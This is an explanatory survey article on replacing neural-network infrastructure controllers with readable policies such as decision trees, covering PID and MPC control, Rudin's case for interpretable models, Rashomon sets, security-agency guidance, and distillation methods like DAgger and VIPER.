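# Interpretable and distilled control policies as replacements for black-box infrastructure controllers

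## Controllers, learned policies and what makes one interpretable

A controller is a device or program that takes measurements from a piece of equipment and determines what the equipment does next. A thermostat is one, and so are the programs that open valves in a chemical plant, stage the chillers in a data centre or reroute current through a power grid. Engineers call the controlled equipment the "plant" and the rule that turns measurements into actions the "policy". For most of the history of automatic control, people wrote policies by hand. Researchers now also produce them by training neural networks through trial and error, but such a policy consists of thousands or millions of numbers whose combined effect no operator can read. Several groups of researchers therefore want to replace these networks, at least in infrastructure, with something people can read: a small decision tree, a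 short formula, a classical controller with a limited learned adjustment, or a controller without deep learning.

### One heated room

For example, a room with an electric heater might have a measured temperature of 20 °C at three in the afternoon. The outdoor temperature is forecast to fall to −3 °C by evening. Electricity costs 0.15 euros per kilowatt-hour now and will cost 0.40 from five until nine. The occupants are comfortable between 19 and 22 °C. The thermostat needs a setpoint, which is the target temperature for the heating.

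Controlling a room's temperature involves two jobs. A regulating loop corrects the heater every few seconds to hold the room at the setpoint. A supervisor picks the setpoint, perhaps every fifteen minutes.

The usual regulating loop is PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative. It works on the error e, the setpoint minus the measured temperature, and sets the heater's output u from the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change:

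u = K × [ e + (1/Tᵢ) × (sum of e over time) + T_d × (rate of change of e) ]

An engineer tunes three numbers: K, Tᵢ and T_d. The proportional term alone leaves a permanent gap between the temperature and its target, because it only produces extra heat while some error remains. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning control, includes a simulation in which a proportional loop settled 0.33 degrees off target after the outdoor temperature fell three degrees. The integral term, which sums past error, closes that gap because it keeps growing until the error is gone. Building engineers mostly leave out the derivative term because rooms respond slowly, so many "PID" loops in buildings are really PI loops.

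A controller set by three easily read numbers can still behave unexpectedly. If the loop stays active while the heating is off overnight, its running sum of past errors grows for hours. In the same review's simulation, the room then overshot by more than six degrees after the morning restart.

The simplest supervisor is a fixed rule. One test facility in the review holds 21 °C from seven in the morning to ten at night and about 15.6 °C otherwise. This rule gives 21 °C at both three and five in the afternoon, even though the price jumps at five.

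An ordinary PID loop receives its setpoint from outside, but engineers can add a slower loop whose output is that setpoint. The slower loop could, for example, compare the day's heating bill with a budget and lower the setpoint as the overspend grows. It would react to the evening price only after the money had been spent.

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the room (how fast heat leaks out and how fast the heater replaces it), a cost to minimise and a list of limits. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes how the controller finds the lowest-cost sequence of actions over a short horizon, carries out only the first, then measures again and repeats the calculation. In the room, heating to 22 °C now and coasting through the expensive hours would probably cost least, so the controller would set 22 °C for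 the next quarter of an hour. A person can read the model, the cost and the limits, but a solver computes each decision.

A neural controller might also set 22 °C. It multiplies the temperature, forecast, price and hour by stored weights, passes the results through further layers of the same kind and outputs a score for each possible setpoint. With two hidden layers of 64 units, a modest size, and five possible setpoints, the network has 4,805 stored numbers. An operator who wants to know why it chose 22 °C would have to work it out from these numbers.

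### How reinforcement learning produces a policy

Nobody types in the 4,805 numbers. They come from reinforcement learning, whose vocabulary the rest of this subject borrows. The state is what the controller has to go on at a given moment: here the temperature, forecast, price and hour. The action is what it sets, here the setpoint. The reward is a score for each step. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give a typical form for buildings, which adds the energy bill to a penalty for discomfort and puts a minus sign in front:

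reward = −[ w₁ × price × energy used + w₂ × degrees outside the comfort band ]

Suppose the heater draws 2 kilowatts for fifteen minutes at the evening price, so the electricity costs 0.20 euros, while the room is half a degree too cold. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.2, the reward is −0.30. With w₂ = 2 it is −1.20, and a controller trained on that reward will keep heating through the price peak. The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. At γ = 0.99 and fifteen-minute steps, the return has an effective horizon of about a day.

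Training starts from arbitrary weights. The network controls the room, usually a simulated one because experiments on occupied buildings are costly, while a program records states, actions and rewards. In one common family of methods, the program then adjusts every weight slightly so that actions followed by a better return than expected become more probable and actions followed by a worse one become less probable. Other methods have the network estimate the return of each action and then take the action with the highest estimate. After enough repetitions, the network may preheat the room before evenings when energy is expensive, although no one programmed it to do so. People choose the inputs, the available actions, the reward and the simulator, but the control rule itself comes from training.

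How much this matters depends on where the network sits. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish four roles for learning in a building. It can tune the gains of an existing PID loop, replace the loop and drive the valve directly, work jointly with MPC, or choose setpoints and schedules for lower-level controllers. A network that can only pick a setpoint between 19 and 22 °C can do limited harm, and the loop beneath it remains readable. The stakes are higher in a power grid. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) gives the standard reasons for distrusting learned controllers there: an action may set off cascading failures, break operating limits, or be hard to justify afterwards.

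### Explaining, replacing, checking

"Interpretable" covers at least three different things in this literature, and a good many disagreements come from mixing them up.

One approach is to explain a black box after the fact. The network keeps controlling the room, and a separate method explains its choice, for instance by reporting that the price mattered most at three o'clock. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls this post-hoc interpretation and contrasts it with transparency, which means understanding the mechanism itself. Post-hoc interpretation doesn't reduce performance, but the explanation can fail to match the mechanism. Lipton describes a system in which one model picks actions in a game and another learns to produce explanations like those human players gave. These explanations may sound plausible and still misdescribe what the first model does.

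Another is replacing the black box with a policy people can read, the course that *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) recommends for high-stakes decisions. For the room, the replacement might be a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action:

- If electricity costs more than 0.30: set 20 °C when the room is below 19.5 °C, and 19 °C otherwise.
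- If it costs 0.30 or less: set 22 °C when the forecast is below freezing, and 21 °C otherwise.

This tree is both the controller and its explanation. Its seven nodes consist of three decision nodes, which contain the tests, and four leaves, which contain the actions.

The last is having a form that a computer can check. Formal verification means proving by computation that a policy meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set, including inputs that were never tested. Suppose the setpoint must never be under 20 °C when the room is below 17 °C. Only one leaf of the tree gives a setpoint under 20 °C, and the path to it requires a room at 19.5 °C or above, so the requirement holds for every price and every forecast. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, chose trees for this reason. Their trees split the state space into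 regions with a single action each, and if the plant's behaviour is also piecewise linear, verification becomes a set of linear inequalities that standard software can solve.

Checking a policy, which means proving that it meets a stated requirement, is easy to confuse with reading it because small trees allow both. But a program can also check some neural networks, as well as trees with hundreds of nodes, which are too large for anyone to read in practice. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) ran such proofs on small neural policies in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* and found that the time needed rose steeply with the size of the network. A proof also covers only the requirements somebody thought to state, so it won't rule out an overheated room unless someone specified that the room must not overheat.

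### Following one decision, reading the whole policy

Reading a model can mean different things. In the strict sense, which Lipton calls simulatability, a person can take the inputs and the model and step through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. Lipton notes that for trees, this can refer to the work a single decision takes or to the size of the whole model.

Tracing one decision can take far less work than understanding the whole policy. A full decision tree ten tests deep has 1,023 decision nodes and 1,024 leaves. An operator with a printout can follow one decision through its ten tests in a minute, which is enough to justify last night's setpoint. An auditor who must approve the controller before anyone installs it has to read all 2,047 nodes and keep track of how they fit together.

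Contrary to the usual ranking, Lipton concludes that deep trees and unwieldy rule lists could be less transparent than a compact neural network. A network for the heated room with a single hidden layer of four units has 45 numbers, far fewer than 2,047, but it is not necessarily easier to understand. Each node of a tree can have a plain description, such as "forecast below freezing", while a weight of −0.73 between two hidden units usually cannot. Lipton treats this as a separate property, decomposability, which a tree can also lose if its tests use heavily engineered inputs that mean nothing to an operator.

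Kohler and colleagues applied the two senses to control policies. They translated trees, linear rules and networks into plain step-by-step code, then measured the running time of one decision and the size of the file. Trees ran faster than networks, but networks could have smaller files than trees with a similar number of parameters. No class of policy gave the best balance of reward and readability on every task. These measurements are stand-ins for interpretability, since no person read the policies, but they make it harder to call a policy interpretable without saying in which sense. The wider field has not settled on a definition either. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes interpretability as ill-defined and sorts models by Lipton's categories.

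### Teachers, students and a misleading 99 per cent

Distillation is the most common way to get a readable policy from an unreadable one. A trained network, the teacher, runs the plant while a program records each state and the teacher's action. A simpler model, the student, then learns to reproduce those actions. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) covers a case similar to the heated room, with students of 3 to 31 decision nodes.

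Fidelity is the share of states in which the student picks the teacher's action. Closed-loop performance is how well the student controls the plant when it runs it. Because the student's own actions then shape the states it meets next, high fidelity does not guarantee good closed-loop performance.

A hypothetical room has only three states: the hour before a hard frost, a warm night and a cold night. Its heater is too weak to warm the room once it has gone cold. The teacher preheats before the frost, and the room stays warm for the remaining 99 steps of the night. The student does not preheat, and the room stays cold for those 99 steps. If each warm step earns one point, the teacher scores 99 and the student scores zero. Yet the student's fidelity over the teacher's night is 99 per cent, because the two policies act identically in the warm and cold states and differ only in the first of the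 100 steps. Fidelity measured over the student's own night is also 99 per cent, so it doesn't reveal the fault either.

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) gives a milder example with the same structure. It has one starting state and two states that the system never leaves once it enters them. The teacher takes the good branch 90 per cent of the time and the student 85 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.99, the paper's formulas give the teacher a return of 79.2 and the student 69.3. Yet the average mismatch that the student is trained to minimise is only about 0.0001, because the one state where the two differ carries a hundredth of the weight.

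*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) attributes the problem to a learned policy's influence on the inputs it later receives. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives the worst case. If a student errs at rate ε on the states the teacher visits, and the penalty for each step is at most 1, then its total penalty over T steps can exceed the teacher's by up to T²ε. For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, that is 100, the largest total penalty possible in a run. Some problems do show this quadratic growth.

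A student policy can match its teacher more often than another student does and still earn less reward. In an example from Bastani and colleagues, one student disagrees with the teacher in a share of states that shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, yet it earns no reward. Another disagrees in a constant share of states and earns nearly the full reward. The outcome depends on whether the student acts correctly in the critical states, where a wrong action loses all later reward.

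Ross and colleagues show that the damage from a student's mistake stays small when the teacher could recover from it within a few steps. Most rooms are forgiving in this way, since the effect of fifteen minutes at the wrong setpoint soon fades. A grid in which one switching action can start a cascade is much less forgiving, and there fidelity alone is a poor guide to how well the student will perform. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports that a tree student scored below its teacher on a simulated running robot, averaging 5,023 points against 8,898, but above it on a lunar-landing task, averaging 233 against 149.

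### The positions, and where they part

For the heated room, the proposals on offer come down to these:

- Install only a policy that people can read, whenever the stakes are high.
- Train the network, copy it into a tree and install the tree.
- Skip the copying and search directly for a symbolic policy, meaning a short formula or program, such as: setpoint = 20 + 0.1 × (10 − forecast) − 5 × (price − 0.20).
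- Keep the daily schedule or the PID loop and let a learned correction move its output by, say, one degree at most. This is a residual controller.
- Do without deep learning and spend the effort on well-tuned rules, linear feedback or MPC.
- Keep the network, and rely on testing, hard limits, formal checks and after-the-fact explanations to make it safe enough.

Some of these are compatible, and an engineer might well choose differently for a room and for a grid. The disagreement between them depends largely on four questions of fact. The first is how much a neural controller gains over well-tuned PID, rules and MPC; if it gains hardly anything, there is little worth copying. The second is how much of that gain is lost when a tree or formula replaces the network. The third is how large the replacement can grow before people can no longer read it in the sense they need, whether for one decision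 or for the whole policy. The fourth is whether people who read it find faults they would otherwise have missed.

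## The case for using only models that people can read

The demand that high-stakes decisions use only readable models owes most to Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. She set it out in a 2018 preprint, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, and has since both defended and narrowed it. The argument runs as follows:

1. A separate explanation of a black box is sometimes wrong, because one that matched it everywhere would make the black box unnecessary.
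2. On structured data with meaningful variables, readable models are often as accurate as black boxes.
3. If many different models do about equally well, a simple one is probably among them.
4. So whoever wants to use a black box has to show that no readable model would do.

Rudin's examples are predictions, mostly about people, such as whether a released prisoner will be arrested again or whether a borrower will default. Unlike a prediction about one borrower, which doesn't change the next borrower's file, a controller's action changes the next measurement, so small errors can build up. A controller's output is also often a number, such as a valve position, instead of a yes or no. Each step of the argument therefore needs a separate test before anyone applies it to a heating system or a power grid.

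### Explanations that fit for the wrong reasons

If an explanation reproduced the black box's whole calculation, people could install the explanation and discard the box. Any less complete explanation must, almost as a matter of logic, be wrong in some cases. Rudin gives the example of an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time. A user who can't tell which 10 per cent of cases it gets wrong has little reason to trust either model.

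At that rate, a controller that decides every fifteen minutes would get nine or ten wrong explanations a day. This count somewhat overstates the problem, because a program can compare the explanation model's choice with the network's actual setpoint and flag every decision where they differ. Exact agreement is also the wrong standard for a continuous output. An explanation model that always comes within 0.1 °C of the real setpoint may be good enough.

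A simple model can match a black box's outputs for the wrong reason, which is harder to detect than disagreement. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. The same confusion could arise with the heated room. Electricity is expensive from five until nine, so "it lowers the setpoint after five" and "it lowers the setpoint when the price is high" fit the records equally well. If the supplier changed the expensive hours, the two explanations would predict different setpoints.

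In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural networks to copy one optimal policy for a simulated taxi, which had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. The networks differed only in their random seed. A model checker, which works through every state a policy can reach, showed that 82 of them behaved identically. Yet a standard measure of which inputs mattered most ranked the inputs differently across networks. The researchers then tested five of these networks on a task with seven jobs. One always succeeded, one succeeded with probability 0.94, one succeeded with probability 0.18, and two never succeeded.

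The taxi is a toy problem, and the experiment doesn't show whether the rankings could have predicted which networks would fail. Still, Rudin's objection to explanations seems to apply to control. An explanation checked only against past behaviour gives little assurance about new conditions.

However, the objection does not apply to distillation. Once a tree copied from the network replaces it in running the plant, the tree's rules show exactly how the plant is controlled. Any mismatch between the tree and the original network then matters only for performance.

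### When readable models are as accurate

Rudin calls it a "myth" that a more accurate model must be less interpretable. COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules based on age, sex and the number of past offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

Results are similar for predicting loan default. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants were asked to build a black box and then explain it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares methods on the competition's data. An eight-layer neural network classified 72.2 per cent of test cases correctly, boosted trees 72.3 per cent and plain logistic regression 73.1 per cent. A readable model that adds up scores for groups of variables reached 73.8 per cent, and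 a single decision tree with seven leaves about 72 per cent. Most of these figures have uncertainties of about two percentage points, so the methods are effectively tied.

One of Rudin's cases concerns infrastructure. From 2007 she worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York's electricity network, using records that went back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. But engineers could read the simpler models, and their comments led the team to correct the data and redefine the problem. These changes improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm had. The case is evidence about prediction rather than control, because the model forecast failures but did not operate the grid.

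Sensor readings in a building or a plant meet the condition in Rudin's 2018 paper because they are structured and each has a plain meaning. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) also limits the claim to noisy problems, in which the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. For example, two borrowers with identical files may behave differently. She classes vision and language as non-noisy, since a photograph of a chair, for instance, always shows a chair. She accepts that complex networks dominate these fields and says that the many-good-models effect may be weaker there.

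Control is hard to place on this scale. Weather and occupants make the cost of heating a room noisy, but the best action in each state, which a policy has to capture, may be a fixed and complicated function of the state.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), as summarised by Rudin and colleagues, explains how noise favours simple models. Noise makes the measured loss vary more from one sample to another, so complicated models fit accidents of the training data and do badly on new data. The analyst notices and switches to a simpler class, in which a larger fraction of the models are good. This depends on data being scarce. Developers who use reinforcement learning with a fast simulator can generate as many heating seasons as they like and average out the noise, which removes much of the pressure towards simpler models.

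A possible reply is that an engineer has no good reason to prefer the more complicated of two policies if their simulated performance differs by less than the simulator's error in modeling real buildings. That would restore something like Rudin's argument, but these papers do not develop it for control.

A small gap in accuracy can also matter more in a control loop than in loan decisions. On loans, losing one percentage point of accuracy means one more mistake in every hundred decisions. For a controller, that one mistake may be a failure to preheat before a frost, which harms performance for the whole night. The claim that readable models perform as well as black boxes therefore needs new evidence for control, from runs in which the readable policy operates the plant. Measured performance losses vary widely by task.

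### Many good models, so probably a simple one

The statistician Leo Breiman gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the existence of many different models that fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which several people give conflicting accounts of one crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f in some class whose loss on the training data is within a margin θ of the best:

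loss(f) ≤ loss(best model) + θ

If the best loan model errs in 27 per cent of cases and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that errs in at most 28 per cent.

A geometric argument shows why a large Rashomon set should contain simple models. Suppose that every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ of it, much as a shallow tree can approximate a deeper one. If non-overlapping balls of radius δ are packed into the Rashomon set, each ball contains a simple model, so the set holds at least as many simple models as balls. The argument requires a simple class that approximates the complicated one and a loss that changes smoothly as the model changes.

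Semenova and colleagues also give a numerical example. If 1 per cent of 100,000 models are good, a random selection of 526 is enough for their performance guarantee to hold with 99 per cent probability. They call the example artificial because nobody picks simple models at random. They also concede that nobody can check the key assumption in practice, because it concerns performance on unseen data. As a rule of thumb, they suggest running several very different algorithms. If all do about equally well, the set of good models is probably large and a search for a simple one is worthwhile. In all 52 public data sets they tried, as they allowed more complicated models, the best model's error fell and then levelled off, while the share of good models shrank.

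Later programs can list every model in such a set for some simple model classes. Rudin and colleagues show a program that found the 1,365 best small trees for a set of rearrest data, and a user can pick a tree from the list that meets further requirements. A heating engineer with a similar list could strike out every tree that heats more when the room is warmer. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that computing the exact set for neural networks is generally intractable, so researchers study the networks that particular training runs produce.

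Rudin and colleagues concede that the many-good-models argument applies when people fit a model to noisy outcomes, but not when they approximate a model that somebody has already chosen. The chosen model is a fixed function without noise, so a simpler copy will generally lose something. The same is true of a tree distilled from a particular network. If a good small policy exists, it may behave quite differently from the network, and a tree trained only to match the network could miss it. Searching directly for a readable policy, as Google did for its data-centre scheduling formula, avoids this difficulty.

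The geometric argument has two problems when applied to control. Semenova and colleagues assume that the data points are independent draws from one fixed distribution, but a controller's actions affect which states it meets. Smoothness is also a problem, because small differences between policies can cause large differences in performance. Under the T²ε worst case of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 point out of a possible 100 over 100 steps requires the simple policy to match the good one in at least 99.99 per cent of the states the good one visits. A class of policies that can approximate another this closely may not be very simple.

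A guarantee requires that much, but plants that tolerate control errors need far less. Two policies can also take different actions in most states and still cost nearly the same to run, for instance if one starts preheating at 3:00 and the other at 3:15. The relevant set in control is therefore all policies with nearly equal return, whether or not their actions match. This set could be large, but the proofs for prediction do not establish that it is, or that it contains a readable policy.

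### Do near-equal simple policies exist?

In their survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and her co-authors say that interpretability is generally harder to achieve in reinforcement learning than in ordinary prediction, because actions have long-term consequences and the learner has to collect its own data. They treat as an open problem the question of which assumptions ensure that some interpretable policy does as well as the black box. They would like a simple test that tells engineers whether such a policy exists before they start looking for it.

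*Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* (2024) gives partial mathematical support for using readable models. It assumes, roughly, that if the value of the next state is a weighted sum of certain features, so is the value of acting now. Under this condition, some optimal policy is always linear. Such a policy scores each action by a weighted sum of the features and takes the action with the highest score. This existence result is exact and does not rely on noise or large sets. But an engineer would have to know that the condition holds for the plant, and the policy would still be hard to read if its features were.

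Another approach bounds how much performance can be lost when a simpler policy replaces a complex one. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) trains the simpler policy by optimising a lower bound on the resulting change in return. The bound uses the "advantage", the expected gain or loss from following the new policy instead of the old, so training concentrates on states where the choice of action matters. This method can't show in advance that a good simple policy exists.

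The rest of the evidence comes from experiments, and for small problems it is encouraging. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained trees of different sizes on standard test tasks and kept the best of six runs. Near-optimal performance took four leaves for balancing a pole on a cart, eight for crossing a small frozen lake, 16 for swinging up a pendulum, and between 64 and 128 for swinging the pole up on the cart before balancing it. Typical networks for such tasks have thousands of parameters. On a problem with 1.5 million states, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, cut an existing tree by 90 per cent while losing 1 per cent of the optimal performance. A much simpler policy that does almost as well is close to what we would expect from the many-good-models argument.

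A slightly tighter limit on size can also rule out every good policy. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports a navigation task in which the best tree found with two levels of tests (at most four leaves) scored 0.06 on a scale where the best trees reach 1. With three levels (at most eight leaves), the score was 1.00. An auditor who insisted on four leaves would have wrongly concluded that no readable policy worked.

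The number of state variables also matters. Kohler and colleagues found fairly readable policies that solved a video game with 20 state variables and a simulated running robot with 17, but none of their baseline policies could solve a game with 180. Controlling a single room seems closer in size to the first two problems, while controlling a transmission grid, with its many lines and substations, seems closer to the last. However, the number of variables is only a crude guide to difficulty.

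The taxi experiment is weaker evidence for using only readable models than the paper's title suggests. Gross and colleagues define the Rashomon effect in control as policies that behave identically but differ internally, and all 82 of their matching policies are neural networks. The experiment shows that many equivalent policies can exist, but not that any of them is simple.

The argument that a problem with many good models probably has a readable one among them is plausible for small control problems but unproven for large ones. Meanwhile, the rule of thumb from prediction, which is to compare how well different methods perform, may help. If tuned PID, MPC, a small tree and a network all run a building at about the same cost, a good readable policy is available. If the network performs much better than the others, such a policy is less likely to exist, although the others may just have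 been poorly tuned.

### Who has to prove what

Rudin suggests two possible rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. Rudin says she has yet to find a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box in her work, which includes healthcare, criminal justice, finance and energy reliability. She also grants that the stricter rule, applied too broadly, could drive companies away from uses of machine learning that would benefit society. Rudin and colleagues later treat interpretable models as the default, with exceptions that include cases where there is no practical way to build one.

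The stricter rule is difficult to apply to controllers. "The same performance" needs a margin, and a 1 per cent difference in energy use matters much more in a large data centre than in one room. Two grid controllers with equal average costs may also behave very differently in a rare emergency. And it is usually impossible to prove that no readable policy performs as well as the black box. For small problems, the program in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* can prove something close to this, that no tree of a given depth does better than the one it has found. But with a two-hour limit, it already had difficulty with four levels of tests on some tasks.

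The weaker rule applies to control much better, because it requires only that somebody look for a good readable policy and publish the result, whether or not one exists. For a controller, that would mean running a tuned PID loop, MPC and a small decision tree on the same simulated or real plant as the neural network. Defenders of neural controllers dispute the default of using readable models, since they think testing and hard limits can provide the safety that readability is meant to provide, but they could still accept the reporting rule.

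### What the security agencies advise

Official advice has moved partly toward this position. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint guidance for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. The US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-published it. Operational technology means the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as industrial control and building management systems.

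The guidance lists a lack of explainability in its table of AI risks. When people can't follow how a model reaches its decisions, they have trouble diagnosing and correcting errors and auditing the system. The guidance says this can lead to longer recovery times, more complicated troubleshooting, reduced availability and risks to physical safety. It gives no measurements of how much longer recovery takes, so the link between poor explainability and slower recovery is based on the agencies' judgement.

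CISA and its partners say operators should consider whether "an established capability meets their needs" before adopting AI. This resembles Rudin's burden of proof, but she compares readable models with unreadable ones, while they compare established technology with newer and more complex AI. An ordinary PID loop passes both tests. A decision tree distilled from a neural network might satisfy Rudin, but it is still a product of machine learning, so operators would presumably have to justify choosing it over the existing controller.

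The agencies also make recommendations for operators who install opaque models anyway. They advise these operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, log the AI's inputs and outputs, set thresholds for safe behaviour, and keep a way to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. They also ask operators to explore, "where possible", either interpretable models or tools that make AI decisions easier to understand. An operator who keeps the network and adds an explanation tool would be following this advice, although the agencies call it an open question whether such tools are adequate for operational technology. The guidance does not require an interpretable model, and its disclaimer makes every recommended action voluntary.

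## Training a neural network and deploying a decision tree copied from it

A decision tree is easier to inspect than a neural network but harder to train as a controller. Researchers who favour distillation therefore train a network to learn the policy, then use a decision tree copied from it to run the plant.

### Why the network comes first

A tree with enough nodes can represent almost any policy, but training a network first can still help. Bastani and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on compressing networks, argue that networks do better because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more. Gradient descent can adjust thousands of weights slightly after each batch of experience. A tree is harder to adjust gradually because its tests are all-or-nothing. Moving a price threshold from 0.30 to 0.31, for example, changes nothing in most states and changes the action completely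 in a few. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, an established method that refits a tree throughout reinforcement learning scored only 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs, while a tree with one test and two leaves, copied from a network, scored the full 200.

Trees also make poor use of data. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) points out that each test near the bottom of a tree is learned from only the few examples that reach it. If 10,000 records pass through a full tree ten tests deep, each of the 1,024 leaves gets about ten of them on average. A trained network can label any number of newly generated examples for training the tree, and it can also provide relative scores for the possible answers.

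Frosst and Hinton trained a decision tree to classify handwritten digits. It classified 94.45 per cent of test images correctly when trained on the true labels alone, and 96.76 per cent when also trained on a neural network's predictions. The network reached 99.21 per cent, so copying closed about half the gap. On a data set of letters described by simple numerical attributes, copying a group of networks improved the tree's accuracy from 78 to 81 per cent, while the networks reached 95.9. These are classification results, but they compare the same kind of tree trained with and without a network's predictions, which few control experiments do.

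Training a network first and then converting it into a tree also has some theoretical support. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives a conversion method that is provably faster than the fastest known methods for learning a tree from data. However, the result assumes that the network's hidden layers encode the tree's intermediate steps in a simple linear way, and the method has to look inside the network to find those steps. The methods engineers use for control rely only on the network's outputs, so the result doesn't cover them.

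### Copying the teacher's own runs

The simplest procedure is to fit a tree to records of the teacher's runs. The usual fitting algorithm, CART, tries every variable and every threshold and keeps the test that best separates the recorded actions. It then repeats the search within each resulting group until the tree reaches its size limit. The method is greedy because it picks each test for its immediate benefit without considering which tests could follow.

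A decision tree fitted to a network's recorded decisions can sometimes perform as well as the network. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) used a task in which an underpowered car has to reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. They fitted trees to 167,085 recorded decisions, and trees with seven or more levels of tests matched the network or did slightly better. In a racing game, trees with 16 levels matched the networks on single tracks. But the racing trees took raw images as input, so each test concerned the brightness of one pixel, and a person reading the trees would learn little about driving.

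Plain copying fails when the student drifts into states that the teacher never visited. Suppose the teacher never lets the temperature in the heated room fall below 19 °C. The records then include no lower temperatures, so at 16 °C the tree takes whatever action is in the nearest branch. That may be "set 19 °C while electricity is expensive", which is sensible in a warm room but poor in a cold one. A small early error can therefore lead the student to states where its decisions are close to arbitrary, and those decisions can take it further from the recorded states.

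A tree can perform much worse when its training data comes only from its teacher. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, ran VIPER, a tree-copying method explained below, on the video game Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21. The tree scored a perfect 21 when it was trained on data from its own games as well as the teacher's. It scored −7.6 when trained on the teacher's games alone, although it matched the teacher about as closely.

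### Labelling the states the student visits

Ross and colleagues designed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and train a first student on them.
2. Let the student run the plant, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher what it would do in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train a new student on all the data collected so far, and return to step 2.
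5. After a set number of rounds, keep the student that performs best in validation.

If an early student lets the room cool to 16 °C, the teacher's output at that temperature is added to the training data, and the next tree can include a test for it. The student's actions determine which states the teacher labels, but they are never used as labels themselves.

Step 3 would be tedious for a human expert, but a network can label thousands of states in seconds. Step 2 is harder to arrange because partly trained student trees have to control the plant. For a power grid or an occupied building, this requires a simulator, and training will only cover the mistakes that the simulator reproduces. The teacher network may also label states poorly if they were rare in its own training, as a room at 16 °C might be.

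DAgger comes with a mathematical guarantee. With plain copying, the worst-case extra penalty grows with the square of the number of steps, T. After enough rounds of DAgger, the best student's extra penalty is at most about

u × T × ε

plus a constant. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards, and ε is the average error of the best available student on the states that all the successive students visited. With T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 2, this term is 2, while the plain-copying limit is 100. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The guarantee also doesn't help a tree that is too small to express the teacher's policy, because ε then stays large however many rounds the program runs.

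### VIPER and the cost of a mistake

DAgger in its basic form counts every disagreement with the teacher equally. That is wasteful for a small tree, which has few tests to spend. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama's method, VIPER, keeps DAgger's loop but gives each state s a weight:

weight(s) = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the expected return if the plant takes action a in state s and the teacher controls it from then on. V(s) is the expected return if the teacher also chooses the first action. The weight is therefore the largest loss of expected return that a single wrong action could cause in that state.

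On a mild night, a controller's two possible setpoints might have values of 10 and 9.9, so the weight is 0.1 and the choice matters little. Before a hard frost, the values might be 10 and 2, so the weight is 8. VIPER draws a new training set from its records in proportion to these weights, so a frost record is 80 times as likely to be drawn as a mild one. If the records contain 98 mild nights and two frosts, the frosts will make up about 62 per cent of the new set. CART then fits a tree to this set, so the tree uses its tests mainly for states where the wrong setpoint loses a lot of value.

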